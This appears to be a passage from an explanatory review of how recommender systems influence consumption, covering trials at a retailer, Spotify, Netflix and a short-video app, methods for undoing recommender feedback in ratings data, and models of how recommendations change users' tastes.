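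A different measure suggests that people did explore. The bestselling category shared at least one buyer with 43 other categories in the control group, and with 61 in the group shown the purchase-based panel. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that recommendations led people to try new kinds of product, but that similar people tried the same ones. Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted this combination with a model in their 2009 paper, *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. Some of the increase in shared buyers may have occurred because buyers shown this panel bought more items, 2.56 each instead of 2.44.

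### Personalized podcasts against popular ones

Spotify's trial compared two kinds of recommendation and had no group without recommendations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in April and May 2019, all of them had a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. The control group's row showed the podcasts most popular with users of the same gender, age group and country. For the treated group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic details.

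Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90% because 36% more people tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed podcasts slightly less often.

To measure each listener's diversity, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy over 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime:

−Σ s × ln(s)

Entropy is calculated from the share of a person's listening in each category. Entropy is 0 if all listening is in one category, 0.69 if it is split evenly between two, and 1.10 if it is split evenly among three. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalization. Listeners also became less alike, as a measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix rose by 5.96%. Total listening was spread more evenly across the top 1,000 podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

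The narrowing of individual listening is the least secure of these results. Personalization brought in many people who would otherwise not have listened, so the listeners in the two groups are different kinds of people. When non-listeners are included with an entropy of zero, average diversity rises by 21%. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and still found a fall in diversity. But they could identify those people only by age, gender and how long ago they had opened their accounts, which reveal little about taste. The row of recommendations also disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast. A person whose first podcast suited them had little reason to sample others, so some of the narrowing may be people finding what they wanted.

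The effects faded quickly after the trial, and some disappeared. Spotify took the row down for a while, then gave the personalized version to everyone in late May. The early fading suggests that two weeks of different recommendations didn't create lasting habits. The later weeks provide little evidence, because by then both groups had the same recommendations.

### Who becomes narrower

At face value, the retailer's recommendations made overall sales more concentrated without changing how varied each customer's purchases were, while Spotify's made each user's listening less varied but spread total listening more widely. Barlacchi and colleagues, who compared individual and collective diversity in simulations, cite the two trials as conflicting evidence.

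| | Retail trial | Podcast trial |
|---|---|---|
| Control group saw | No recommendations | Podcasts popular with similar users |
| Treated group saw | Products bought or viewed by the same people | Podcasts chosen from the user's music listening |
| Updates during the trial | Every three days | None |
| Length | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Variety per person | No consistent change | Lower among listeners |
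| Concentration of the total | Higher | Lower |

The findings on individuals conflict only weakly, because one trial found less variety among a changing group of listeners and the other used a measure that could barely register a change. The findings on the market do conflict. Holtz and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they measured kinds of content, whereas earlier work measured the concentration of sales. But their own Gini coefficient for individual podcasts fell, so using the same measure doesn't remove the disagreement. The length of the trials can't explain it either.

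The difference between the control groups is a better explanation. Suppose 100 people choose evenly among 20 items without recommendations, among 10 with a personalized recommender, and among 2 when they see only a bestseller list. The personalized recommender then halves the number of items chosen compared with no recommendations, but multiplies it by five compared with the bestseller list. The retail trial made the first comparison, and the podcast trial made one close to the second. A list of hits probably also covers several categories, such as news, comedy and crime, so it may have made the podcast control group's listening more varied than it would have been without any list.

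The algorithms could matter as well. A method based on shared purchases has little data on a product that few people have bought, whereas Spotify's network could use data on a person's taste in music. The products also differ, since a shopper sees recommendations related to the item on the page, while a podcast listener may return to the same show every week. A trial with all three conditions on one platform could separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the baseline, but neither trial included all three.

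### Netflix with two months of improvements withheld

The most informative recent trial withheld improvements to a recommender but left the recommender in place. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommendation system as it stood at the start, while everyone else in the trial got each update as Netflix released it. The updates included new model designs and different weights for plays and thumbs-up ratings.

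The updates shifted recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards titles in the middle of the popularity range. The bottom half of the catalogue hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the titles' squared shares, which is 1 if everyone plays one title and 0.1 if ten titles share the plays equally. The index fell by 5.7% for recommendations but only 1.2% for plays, presumably in part because people also search for titles and continue series they have already started.

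Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%, about twice the rise in total plays. Better recommendations therefore made individuals' viewing a little more varied and total viewing a little less concentrated. This doesn't fit the pattern from either earlier trial, but the baseline also differed from both of theirs, since the control group already had one of the world's most developed recommenders. Because the trial measured only what two months of engineering added to that system, it can't show what Netflix's viewers would watch without recommendations.

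The only evidence on that question comes from a model. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modeled the viewing choices of two million Netflix users in the United States, then calculated what would happen under other recommenders. Replacing the current system with a popularity recommender would reduce engagement by 12% and make consumption much less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity. If the model is right, personalization makes Netflix viewing much more diverse than a list of hits would, but not more diverse than random picks would. This supports the idea that the choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement between the retail and podcast trials.

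The 16% loss is far smaller than the roughly 80% of viewing that Aridor and colleagues attribute to recommendations. Random recommendations still put titles in front of people, so the 16% doesn't measure the loss from having no recommendations. But many viewers would evidently find something else to watch.

Zielnicki and colleagues also estimate why people who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than average users who aren't. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to those people's existing taste for the title, 41.9% to their stronger response to the recommendation, and 6.8% to the effect that recommending it would have on anyone. That last effect triples an average user's chance of watching. Suppose it raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If that increase is 6.8% of the gap, the people who actually get the recommendation have about a 30 in 1,000 chance of watching. Without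 it, they would still have about a 16 in 1,000 chance because of their taste. By this rough calculation, about half of the plays would have happened anyway, compared with three quarters of the clicks on Amazon.

The model learns from ordinary closed-loop data and assumes that, after accounting for the information the recommender had about a user, the remaining variation in recommendations is as good as random. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against an experiment that randomly gave some categories more or less room on people's screens. Its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with their actual switching. This is a good result for modest changes to the home page, but it may not hold for replacing the whole recommender, which is a much larger change.

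### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In the Spotify trial the recommendations stayed fixed, so people's responses could not influence what they saw next. Responses could affect later recommendations in a trial on a Chinese short-video app, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a week in 2022, the app promoted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system slightly raised these videos' scores for a random tenth of users, until each user had received one. The analysis covers 100,000 users from that group and 100,000 from the control group.

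The campaign backfired, with late-night use 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the treated group while it ran. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six weeks after the promotion ended, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The promotion changed at most one video per user, in an app that serves about 400 a day.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. In their account, the system learned of these users' interest from their responses to the promotion, then gave them a more engaging feed. The mix of recommended videos did change for weeks, which fits this account. But over the following eight weeks, the share of videos about games rose by 3.89%, while the share about celebrity entertainment, the interest the system would have learned about, rose by only 0.58%. People who stayed up later may instead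 have got more of what the app usually recommends at night, and the habit may have persisted.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, the users who saw one because of the promotion must have nearly doubled their late-night viewing after a clip that typically lasted less than 30 seconds. Because the trial was randomized, it is good evidence that the campaign raised usage. A feedback loop would produce the persistence, but the trial doesn't establish that the recommender's learning was the cause.

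### What control groups share with everyone else

None of these control groups represents people who have never used a recommender. About half of the retailer's visitors had been to the site before, and Netflix's subscribers were used to its recommendations. Spotify came closest by choosing people who had never streamed a podcast there, but they had listened to music on the service, which also recommends music. The neural network used that listening to choose their podcasts. Spotify also reused the same groups of users from one experiment to the next, so people in a group shared a history of earlier treatments.

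The groups also share training data. The retailer's model was trained on at least 60 days of records from the whole site, and visitors with the purchase-based panel made about an eighth of the purchases during the trial. If sales were steady, those purchases made up 2% or 3% of the model's training data by the end. The trial therefore tested how a panel of recommendations affects shoppers, but hardly tested what happens when a recommender learns from its own effects. Sharing data can also harm one of the groups, as it harmed the simpler recommender in the simulation by Merkov and colleagues.

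A platform could complete the feedback loop within each group by training a separate model on that group's records, but two weeks would still be too short. In Weng and colleagues' simulation of city restaurants, a venue dropped out of the training data only after four months without visits, longer than any of these trials lasted.

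## Recovering preferences from ratings a recommender has influenced

Outsiders can't run trials on a platform, and the trials that platforms run compare people whose habits formed around recommendations. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) instead estimates what a site's ratings would have been without its recommender, using a single snapshot of the ratings with no dates and no record of what the site recommended. The method gives Netflix and MovieLens higher scores for recommender influence than a joke site and a music experiment. But a snapshot doesn't show whether people rated the same films alike because they share a taste or because a recommender steered them, so the method has to rely on an assumption to separate the two.

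### How accepted recommendations enter the table

In the model, the ratings on a site are the true ratings plus the recommendations that people accepted:

R_obs = R_true + H ⊙ (R_obs S)

R_obs is the observed table of users' ratings of items. S contains the similarity between each pair of items, based on how the same people rated them. The product R_obs S predicts a user's rating of an item from their ratings of similar items. H contains a 1 wherever a user followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and a 0 elsewhere. ⊙ multiplies H and R_obs S entry by entry, so only accepted recommendations count. Because R_obs is on both sides of the equation, recommendations that people accept influence later ones.

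The ratings in R_true are "true" only in that the recommender did not influence them. They still reflect advertisements and friends' advice, and they cover only the items people would have rated without the recommender.

Nobody knows H, so Sinha and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The recommender works as in the equation, by predicting from similar items. In a 2017 talk with the same title as the paper, Gleich calls this reasonable for early recommenders.
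2. In any given round, all users accept all recommendations with the same probability. If similar films predict that someone will rate a film 1.6 stars above their average, and the probability is 0.5, the model adds 0.8 stars. A real person would either accept or not, so this describes expected behaviour.
3. The recommender hardly changes a user's average rating or the overall size of an item's column of ratings. The model can then subtract each user's average and scale each item to the same size, both in the observed table and in the true one.
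4. A single probability, α, describes all rounds. Effects that have gone round the loop twice count α² and those that have gone round three times count α³.
5. These repeated effects shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Sinha and colleagues ensure this by rescaling the table, so they recover the true ratings only up to a constant factor.

They interpret the last three assumptions as limiting the recommender's power. Either the snapshot covers a short period, or the recommender's effect is small compared with some stronger true effect.

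### Weakening the strongest patterns

The correction changes the table's singular values. Any table of ratings is a sum of simple patterns, each consisting of a weight for every user and a weight for every item. For example, a pattern might give high weights to horror fans and to horror films, so that multiplying a fan's weight by a horror film's weight produces a high rating. Each pattern's singular value is its strength in the table.

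Suppose a pattern has a true strength of t. The first round of recommendations adds αt³, because the prediction multiplies the ratings (t) by similarities that also come from the ratings (t²). Each further round multiplies the addition by αt² again. The observed strength, o, is therefore

o = t + αt³ + α²t⁵ + … = t / (1 − αt²)

Multiplying out gives αot² + t − o = 0, and the positive solution is

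t = (−1 + √(1 + 4αo²)) / (2αo)

The method replaces each observed strength with this value and puts the table back together, leaving the users' and items' weights as they were.

| Observed strength | True strength if α = 0 (no recommender) | If α = 0.5 | If α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.732 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.228 | 0.905 |

With α = 1, an observed strength of 1 comes from a true strength of 0.618, because 0.618 + 0.236 + 0.090 + 0.034 + … = 1. The correction barely changes weak patterns and reduces the strongest ones most. A pattern that was 50 times as strong as another in the observed table is only about nine times as strong after the correction.

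Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for every real dataset, rather than estimating it from the data, because this value makes the recommender's effects easiest to see. This choice fits poorly with their assumption that the effects are limited.

### Scoring the influence

To find the ratings that the recommender influenced, Sinha and colleagues plot each item's observed ratings against the corrected ones. They expect the points to lie on a straight line if there was no recommender. They fit this line with RANSAC, which tries lines through many small random samples of the points and keeps the line with the most points close to it, so a few outliers have little effect on the fit.

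They then rotate and rescale the plot so that the line becomes the vertical axis. A rating at horizontal distance x and vertical distance y gets a score of √(x² − y²), or zero if y is larger than x. A rating with x = 0.5 and y = 0.3 scores 0.4, while one with x = 0.3 and y = 0.5 scores zero. The score for a whole dataset is the share of its ratings that score above zero.

The first test of the method used 1,000 simulated users and 100 items. A recommender based on item similarity ran for ten rounds, so it was known which ratings it had caused. The method identified these ratings well, though less well when the recommender started with fewer true ratings. The overall score rose with the recommender's real effect. The results are reported as curves, with no single number for accuracy.

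The test was easy because the simulated recommender belongs to the family that the method assumes, and because each item has a single quality score. Users differ only in how generous they are, how strongly they respond to quality, and random noise. The simulation has no groups with distinct tastes, such as horror fans and comedy fans, so it doesn't test whether the method can tell a group with a shared taste from a group that a recommender created.

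On real data, the scores look plausible at first:

| Dataset | Possible source of feedback | Ratings per item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jester-2 (jokes) | Recommender, after some fixed jokes | 12,300 | 0.039 |
| Jester-1 (jokes) | The same | 6,150 | 0.049 |
| Music Lab, weaker influence | Download counts | 520 | 0.107 |
| Fine Foods | No explicit recommender | 66 | 0.121 |
| Music Lab, stronger influence | Download counts and song order | 490 | 0.151 |
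| RateBeer | No explicit recommender | 120 | 0.153 |
| Wine Ratings | No explicit recommender | 36 | 0.160 |
| BeerAdvocate | No explicit recommender | 150 | 0.222 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 5,950 | 0.266 |
| MovieLens-100K | Recommender | 140 | 0.283 |
| MovieLens-1M | Recommender | 390 | 0.303 |
| MovieLens-10M | Recommender | 1,360 | 0.382 |

### Music Lab as a check

On most sites, nobody knows how strongly other people's choices influenced the ratings. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) controlled this influence in their Music Lab experiment, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them from one to five stars, and download the ones they wanted. About a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight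 separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in each world started from zero.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who saw the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. Downloads were more unequal in every world that showed counts than among people who chose independently, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. A good measure of influence should therefore score the second experiment higher, and Sinha and colleagues' method does, giving it 0.151 and the first 0.107.

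This is the best real-world evidence for the method, but it is weaker than Sinha and colleagues suggest. They describe the dataset with weaker influence as having no download counts, but its 7,149 users match the total for the first experiment, in which 5,708 people saw counts. The comparison is therefore between weaker and stronger influence, which is how Salganik (2008) labels the two experiments in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*.

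The share of women also differed between the experiments, from 36.4% of participants in the first to 73.9% in the second, because the researchers recruited through different parts of the same website. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this difference affected their findings much, but it could easily change the patterns of taste in a ratings table. Each dataset also appears to pool all eight worlds, so people who followed the crowd in one world may have ended up with different songs from those who followed it in another.

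Sinha and colleagues don't report a cleaner test that Salganik's data would allow. The data files list the ratings separately for each world, so one could score the independent participants and each influenced world within the same experiment. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so a higher score in the influenced worlds would be hard to explain by taste.

### Scores where there should be none

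Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues (2001), who built Jester, describe it in *Eigentaste* as a joke recommender, although it is supposed to be the control without one. The site asked every visitor to rate the same ten jokes, then recommended others and collected ratings of those too. Users in the Jester-1 data rated about 25 jokes each. If the data come from the version that Goldberg and colleagues describe, roughly 60% of the ratings were for jokes the site had picked, but the influence score is 5%.

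The recommender selected the jokes that people rated, which limits what we can learn from the score. It may have had little effect on the ratings themselves, because people read each joke and said honestly whether it was funny. But much of the algorithmic confounding in recommender data comes from sincere opinions about items the system selected.

The review sites have the opposite problem. Gleich says that they had no explicit recommenders, yet they score between 0.12 and 0.22, and BeerAdvocate's score is close to Netflix's. He points out that the model counts any feedback as a recommender effect, which could include reviewers reading each other's reviews. Sinha and colleagues, however, suggest that the beer and wine sites score high because people's evaluations depend on common features, such as a wine's age or a beer's alcohol content. That would be shared taste, which the score is supposed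 to exclude.

A NIPS 2016 referee for *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* noticed that the scores for films, alcohol and food seemed to rise with the number of ratings per item. In the table, the rank correlation between the two is 0.74 across those eight datasets. Jester is an exception, with very many ratings per joke and the lowest scores, so the number of ratings can't fully explain the scores.

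It does cast doubt on Sinha and colleagues' view that recommender effects building up over time caused the rise across the three MovieLens datasets. The datasets also differ in the share of user-film pairs that users had rated, which was about 15% in the smallest, 6% in the middle one and 2% in the largest. Sinha and colleagues also kept only the 1,500 strongest patterns for the largest dataset but used all of them for the other two.

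They take Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommender matched people's true tastes better than MovieLens's did. The lower score could equally mean that Netflix's users paid less attention to recommendations.

### Taste and influence in the same table

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, calling the true table "a convenient fiction". Gleich told his audience that "doing this is impossible" without strong models. He added that even interviews might not help, because people may not remember an advertisement that influenced them.

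In the table of singular values, an observed strength of 1 could come from a taste of strength 0.618 that a recommender amplified, or from a taste of strength 1 on a site with no recommender. Both histories produce exactly the same ratings. Data from more users wouldn't help, because the ratings don't record why each person rated what they did.

The influence score can't distinguish the recommender's influence from shared taste, because the method calculates the corrected table from the observed one alone. If all patterns were equally strong, the correction would shrink them in the same proportion and every point in the plot would lie on a straight line. Points can leave the line only if some patterns are stronger than others or the calculation dropped the weakest ones. A pattern can be strong because of the recommender's influence or because a large group of people really do like the same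 things.

Jester's ratings contain strong patterns that didn't come from a recommender. Goldberg and colleagues found that two patterns explained nearly half of the variation in ratings of the ten fixed jokes, compared with a fifth if opinions on different jokes had been unrelated. Suppose those two patterns explain exactly half, in equal parts, and the other eight share the rest equally. Each strong pattern is then twice as strong as each weak one, and the correction with α = 1 reduces that to 1.3 times. The correction therefore removes part of the real differences in people's sense of humour, or perhaps in how generously they rate jokes overall, which Goldberg and colleagues didn't subtract. Jester's low influence score suggests that the score can be low even when the correction causes a distortion of this size.

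The checks on individual Netflix titles are similarly ambiguous. Sinha and colleagues expected television series to have low scores, because people commit to a series for its own sake, and Indian films to have high scores, because immigrants might find them through recommendations. Both expectations held. The 840 items with the lowest scores included about 90 television titles, more than any other group of that size, while Indian films were more common at higher scores. Of the Indian films, the Oscar-nominated *Lagaan* had the lowest score.

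But a small group of viewers who like Indian films and rate many of them would also produce a strong pattern without Netflix's influence. The same referee asked whether the result might depend on how much viewers agree about a title, since a title that everyone likes might show no effect.

The most specific check compares seasons of the same show. In 31 of 40 shows, the first season had a higher influence score than the second, as expected if Netflix mostly recommended first seasons. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in 3,000 tries. However, people who disliked the first season tend not to watch the second, so the audiences would differ even if nobody followed recommendations.

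Dividing ratings into true and recommended ones is also a problem, because many are both. On Amazon, about three quarters of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. Deleting all ratings that followed a recommendation would therefore remove many that reflect genuine preferences.

Several NIPS referees asked what the corrected ratings were for and whether they would improve recommendations. Gleich listed that as an open question, along with how well the method would perform when tested against a log of what a site had recommended. Yandex Music's labels showing which listens and likes came from recommendations now make a rough version of that test possible.

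### Later attempts

Later methods rely on different assumptions or use more information. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) also uses the record of which films each person rated, regardless of score. One model uses this record to estimate how likely each user was to come across each film. A second model predicts ratings from the user's tastes, the film's attributes and that estimate. Suppose a viewer mostly watches westerns but gave high ratings to two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. Ordinary matrix factorization gives little weight to two ratings among many. The two-model method gives them more weight because she liked the only Korean dramas she was likely to see.

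Wang and colleagues report that their method recommends better than existing methods on simulated and real data. It can't detect a hidden cause that affects only one film, since it relies on causes that lead people to several films. It also doesn't separate the recommender's influence from people's taste. Horror fans see many horror films both because they look for them and because the site shows them, and the estimated likelihood of seeing a film combines the two. That may be fine for predicting ratings, but it doesn't answer Sinha and colleagues' question. For a proper test, Wang and colleagues recommend using ratings of randomly chosen items, as in the Yahoo! Music and Coat datasets.

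Xu, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, try to isolate the earlier recommender, which they treat as a stand-in for all hidden influences. They train a neural network to summarize the ratings, with a penalty for revealing which user the summary describes. They treat what remains as outside influence, and a second model takes it into account when learning preferences. This works only if the influence is independent of the user, which is a reasonable assumption for a promotion shown to everybody but not for a personalized recommender, which chooses items based on who the user is.

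Xu and colleagues also use a dataset called Reasoner, in which people both rated items and stated whether they liked them. Users liked many of the items they had given a low rating, which Xu and colleagues see as a sign of the earlier recommender's influence. But they counted every rating below four as negative, so a three-star rating for a film the user quite liked would count as a mismatch even if no recommender had influenced it.

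A platform doesn't have to guess so much, because it has records of its own decisions. Krauth and colleagues' 2022 correction uses the probability that the system would recommend each item at each step, given everything it had recorded up to then. An outsider with a single ratings table can't calculate these probabilities. Krauth and colleagues class Sinha and colleagues' method among those that work from a static dataset. Their own method works even if the system never recommends an item to the same person twice. Ordinary inverse propensity weighting fails under that rule because the probability of recommending an item again is zero.

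Another way to tell influence from taste is to change the influence. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts returned to Music Lab and reversed the songs' displayed popularity in some worlds, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. One song with 10 downloads was initially shown with 31. Every world had the same songs, and participants were randomly assigned to see genuine or reversed counts, so shared taste can't explain a difference between the worlds. According to Salganik's data, participants downloaded an average of 1.4 songs where the counts were genuine and 1.1 where they were reversed.

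## When recommendations change the tastes being measured

The corrections described so far treat a person's taste as fixed and try to undo the recommender's effect on what that person saw. Dividing a like by its propensity, for example, adjusts for how often the platform showed an item, but not for what seeing the item did to the viewer. Chaney and colleagues stated this assumption for their 2018 simulation, in which a user's utility from an item is "approximately static over time". If exposure changes what people like, even a random sample measures tastes that the recommender has already altered. Several models show how this could mislead an evaluation. Experiments have found that recommendations change the ratings people give and what they expect to enjoy, but the evidence for lasting changes in taste is weak.

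### A prediction that makes itself true

Suppose a video app has two topics, cooking and travel. At first, every user would click on 40% of the cooking videos they saw and 60% of the travel videos. The recommender wrongly predicts a click rate of 80% for cooking and 50% for travel, so it shows each user one cooking video a day. Each cooking video a user sees moves their click rate for cooking a tenth of the way from its current level to 80%. The first video raises it from 40% to 44%, and after n videos it is 80 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ percent.

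| Cooking videos shown | Click rate, cooking | Click rate, travel (if shown) | Error of the 80% prediction | Topic a random test would favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 40 points | Travel |
| 10 | 66% | 60% | 14 points | Cooking |
| 20 | 75% | 60% | 5 points | Cooking |
| 30 | 78% | 60% | 2 points | Cooking |

The error almost disappears within a month, although nobody has improved the model. In a holdout test on each day's records, the prediction that a user will click is right 40% of the time at the start and 78% at the end. The prediction becomes accurate because the platform acts on it. If travel videos had the same effect on viewers, a prediction of 80% for travel would also come true, and each user would click on about 22 videos that month instead of 20.

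The log contained no travel videos, so it couldn't show that users preferred travel. It did record their early lack of interest in cooking, but those records drop out of the training data if the platform uses only recent data, as the recommenders in the city simulation did with their four-month window. If the platform keeps everything, the average click rate for cooking over the month is 67%, which hides the change. Plotting the clicks by date would show the rise, but not whether users had come to like cooking or the recommender had got better at choosing cooking videos.

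In the earlier example, showing items A and B at random revealed which one people preferred. Here, the result depends on when the platform starts showing videos at random. On the first day, it would have favoured travel by 60% to 40%. From the seventh cooking video onwards, it favours cooking. The later result correctly reflects users' current tastes and is a good guide to what they will click on tomorrow, but it can't show what they liked a month ago. To find out what they would like today without the recommender, the platform would have had to withhold it from some randomly chosen users, starting on the first day.

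### When interest runs to an extreme

Interest in cooking levels off at 80%. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study when interest would instead keep growing. They represent a user's interest in each item, which may be a single video or a whole topic, by a number μ. This number is positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it, and it can change each time the item is shown.

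To measure how far the user's interests have moved, they square the change in each item's number since the start, add up the squares and take the square root. If interest in one topic has risen by 3 and interest in another has fallen by 4, the distance is 5. Their two definitions of degeneracy describe what happens to this distance over unlimited time, with probability 1:

- Weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The distance eventually exceeds any limit, though it may shrink again in between.
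- Strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The distance exceeds any limit and eventually stays above it.

The simplest rule they study is μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b, for an item that the system keeps showing. If k is positive, liking or dislike grows exponentially, unless interest starts exactly at the balance point. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. In the cooking example, k = −0.1 and b = 8, so interest settles at 8/0.1 = 80. The loop isn't degenerate, because interest doesn't run to an extreme, but a random test still can't recover the original taste.

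Jiang and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for degeneracy when responses involve chance. Interest is weakly degenerate if the probabilities vary smoothly and there is some level such that any showing might raise interest when it is at or above that level, and might lower it when it is at or below that level. Interest is strongly degenerate if, in addition, no single showing can change it by more than a fixed amount, and the average change is clearly upwards when interest is very high and clearly downwards when it is very low.

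The condition for weak degeneracy is mild, as Jiang and colleagues say, because almost any taste that wanders up and down meets it. The condition for strong degeneracy, which they also call mild, is more demanding. It requires people who already love a topic to love it more, on average, each time they are shown it, and it fails if they get bored.

Their analysis also separates the echo chamber from the filter bubble. They define an echo chamber as the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest, and study it by imagining a system with only one item, so the recommender has nothing to choose. A filter bubble is the system's selection of a limited range of items. In their account, the user's reactions determine whether interest degenerates when an item is shown repeatedly, and the recommender influences how fast by showing the item more or less often. The model has a single user, so it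 doesn't predict homogenization. Users could each become obsessed with a different topic and end up less alike than before.

### Five recommenders and a hundred topics

Jiang and colleagues then simulate a user who sees five of 100 topics at each of 5,000 steps. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in the topic. This is 50% when μ is 0 and 73% when μ is 1. A click adds δ to μ, and ignoring the topic subtracts δ. Each topic has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

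Two of the five recommenders are bandit algorithms, which balance trying out items against repeating those that have already succeeded. The table lists the recommenders by how fast they move the user's interests away from their starting point, fastest first.

| Recommender | Topics it shows | When new topics keep arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the largest δ | Still degenerates |
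| Oracle | Those with the highest current interest, known exactly | Still degenerates |
| Thompson sampling (bandit) | Those that score highest when it draws a plausible click rate for each topic from past clicks | Stops if the pool grows in proportion to time |
| Upper confidence bound (bandit) | Any not yet shown, then those with the highest click rate plus a bonus for having few showings | Nearly stops even if the pool grows more slowly |
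| Random | Any | Stops even if the pool grows more slowly |

The paper's long-run formulas imply that the optimal oracle changes a user's interests about seven times as fast as random choice does. The oracle ignores whether the user likes a topic, so it pushes some interests towards strong dislike and can't also maximize clicks, contrary to the paper's assumption. Under every recommender except the random one, both the topics shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five.

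Accuracy speeds up degeneration. The oracle recommender, which knows the user's interests exactly, shows the user's favourites, gets clicks, and so strengthens those interests further. Jiang and colleagues argue that perfect accuracy drives interests to an extreme fastest if the fastest-growing interests eventually become the strongest. That condition explains why exploration, in the form of a little random error added to the oracle's estimates, made degeneration faster. The errors sometimes brought in topics that grew on the user more quickly than the original favourites. Larger errors slowed degeneration down. A small amount of exploration can therefore help a system find the topics a user gets hooked on most easily.

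A larger pool of topics sped up degeneration under both oracles, which had more extreme topics to choose from, but slowed it under the other three methods. With 10,000 topics, the upper confidence bound method needs 2,000 of the 5,000 steps to show each topic once. A larger pool only delays degeneration. A system can prevent it by showing each item a limited number of times, which requires a pool that grows at least in proportion to time.

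By that argument, slower growth shouldn't have been enough for any of the recommenders. It seemed to be enough in one run, where the number of added topics grew with the square root of time. But that run was probably too short to show the drift, since random choice would have shown each original topic only about 130 times in 10,000 steps. The remedy also depends on what counts as an item. An app may add thousands of videos a day but hardly any new topics, and a new cooking video presumably feeds the same interest as the old ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that items are independent, and list this among their main limitations.

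They also conclude that interest in every topic becomes extreme, but this follows from their theorem only when δ is positive. If δ is −0.005, a click lowers interest and ignoring the topic raises it, so the user tires of the topic and later recovers. Interest then mostly stays within about 0.15 of zero. It still meets the definition of weak degeneracy, because a long enough run of coincidences would move it arbitrarily far from zero. But at one showing a second, it would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach 1, so weak degeneracy alone is no cause for alarm.

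### Accurate predictions and bored listeners

The results of these models depend heavily on how repeated exposure affects enjoyment. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates users who show the mere-exposure effect, a tendency to like things more after encountering them. Recommenders that kept closely to their top predictions got more engagement, and a stronger mere-exposure effect widened their lead. A platform that compares recommenders by engagement could therefore choose one for changing users' tastes rather than for serving the tastes they already had.

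*Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* presents an economic model in which enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity up to a point, then falls as the listener gets sick of it (described in Knight, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, 2026). A song can therefore get high engagement because it is good or just because the listener knows the style well enough to appreciate it, and low engagement because it is bad or because the style is still too unfamiliar.

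In this model, a platform can make mistakes even if it understands how familiarity works. If it judges a new style after a few weeks, it will drop the style before listeners have learned to like it, which Knight calls myopia. The retail, podcast and Netflix trials were all far too short to detect tastes that take years to form.

The other mistake, causal misspecification, is to treat engagement as a fixed property of the content and overlook how the platform itself makes the content familiar or stale. The platform then settles into what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way.

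Suppose a listener's enjoyment of any style is 3 out of 10 when it is new, 8 after moderate exposure and 4 when the platform has overplayed it. A platform that has overplayed funk and rarely plays hip-hop correctly predicts 4 for funk and 3 for hip-hop. It keeps playing funk, and the listener's enjoyment stays at 4. If it played hip-hop for a while instead, enjoyment of either style could rise to 8. A holdout test can't reveal this, because the log contains no responses to funk after a break or to hip-hop once it is familiar.

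In the model, a platform can also get stuck recommending both a good item and a poor one. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) calls this straddling. The platform recommends the good item so often that the user tires of it, and the poor one just often enough to confirm that it is poor.

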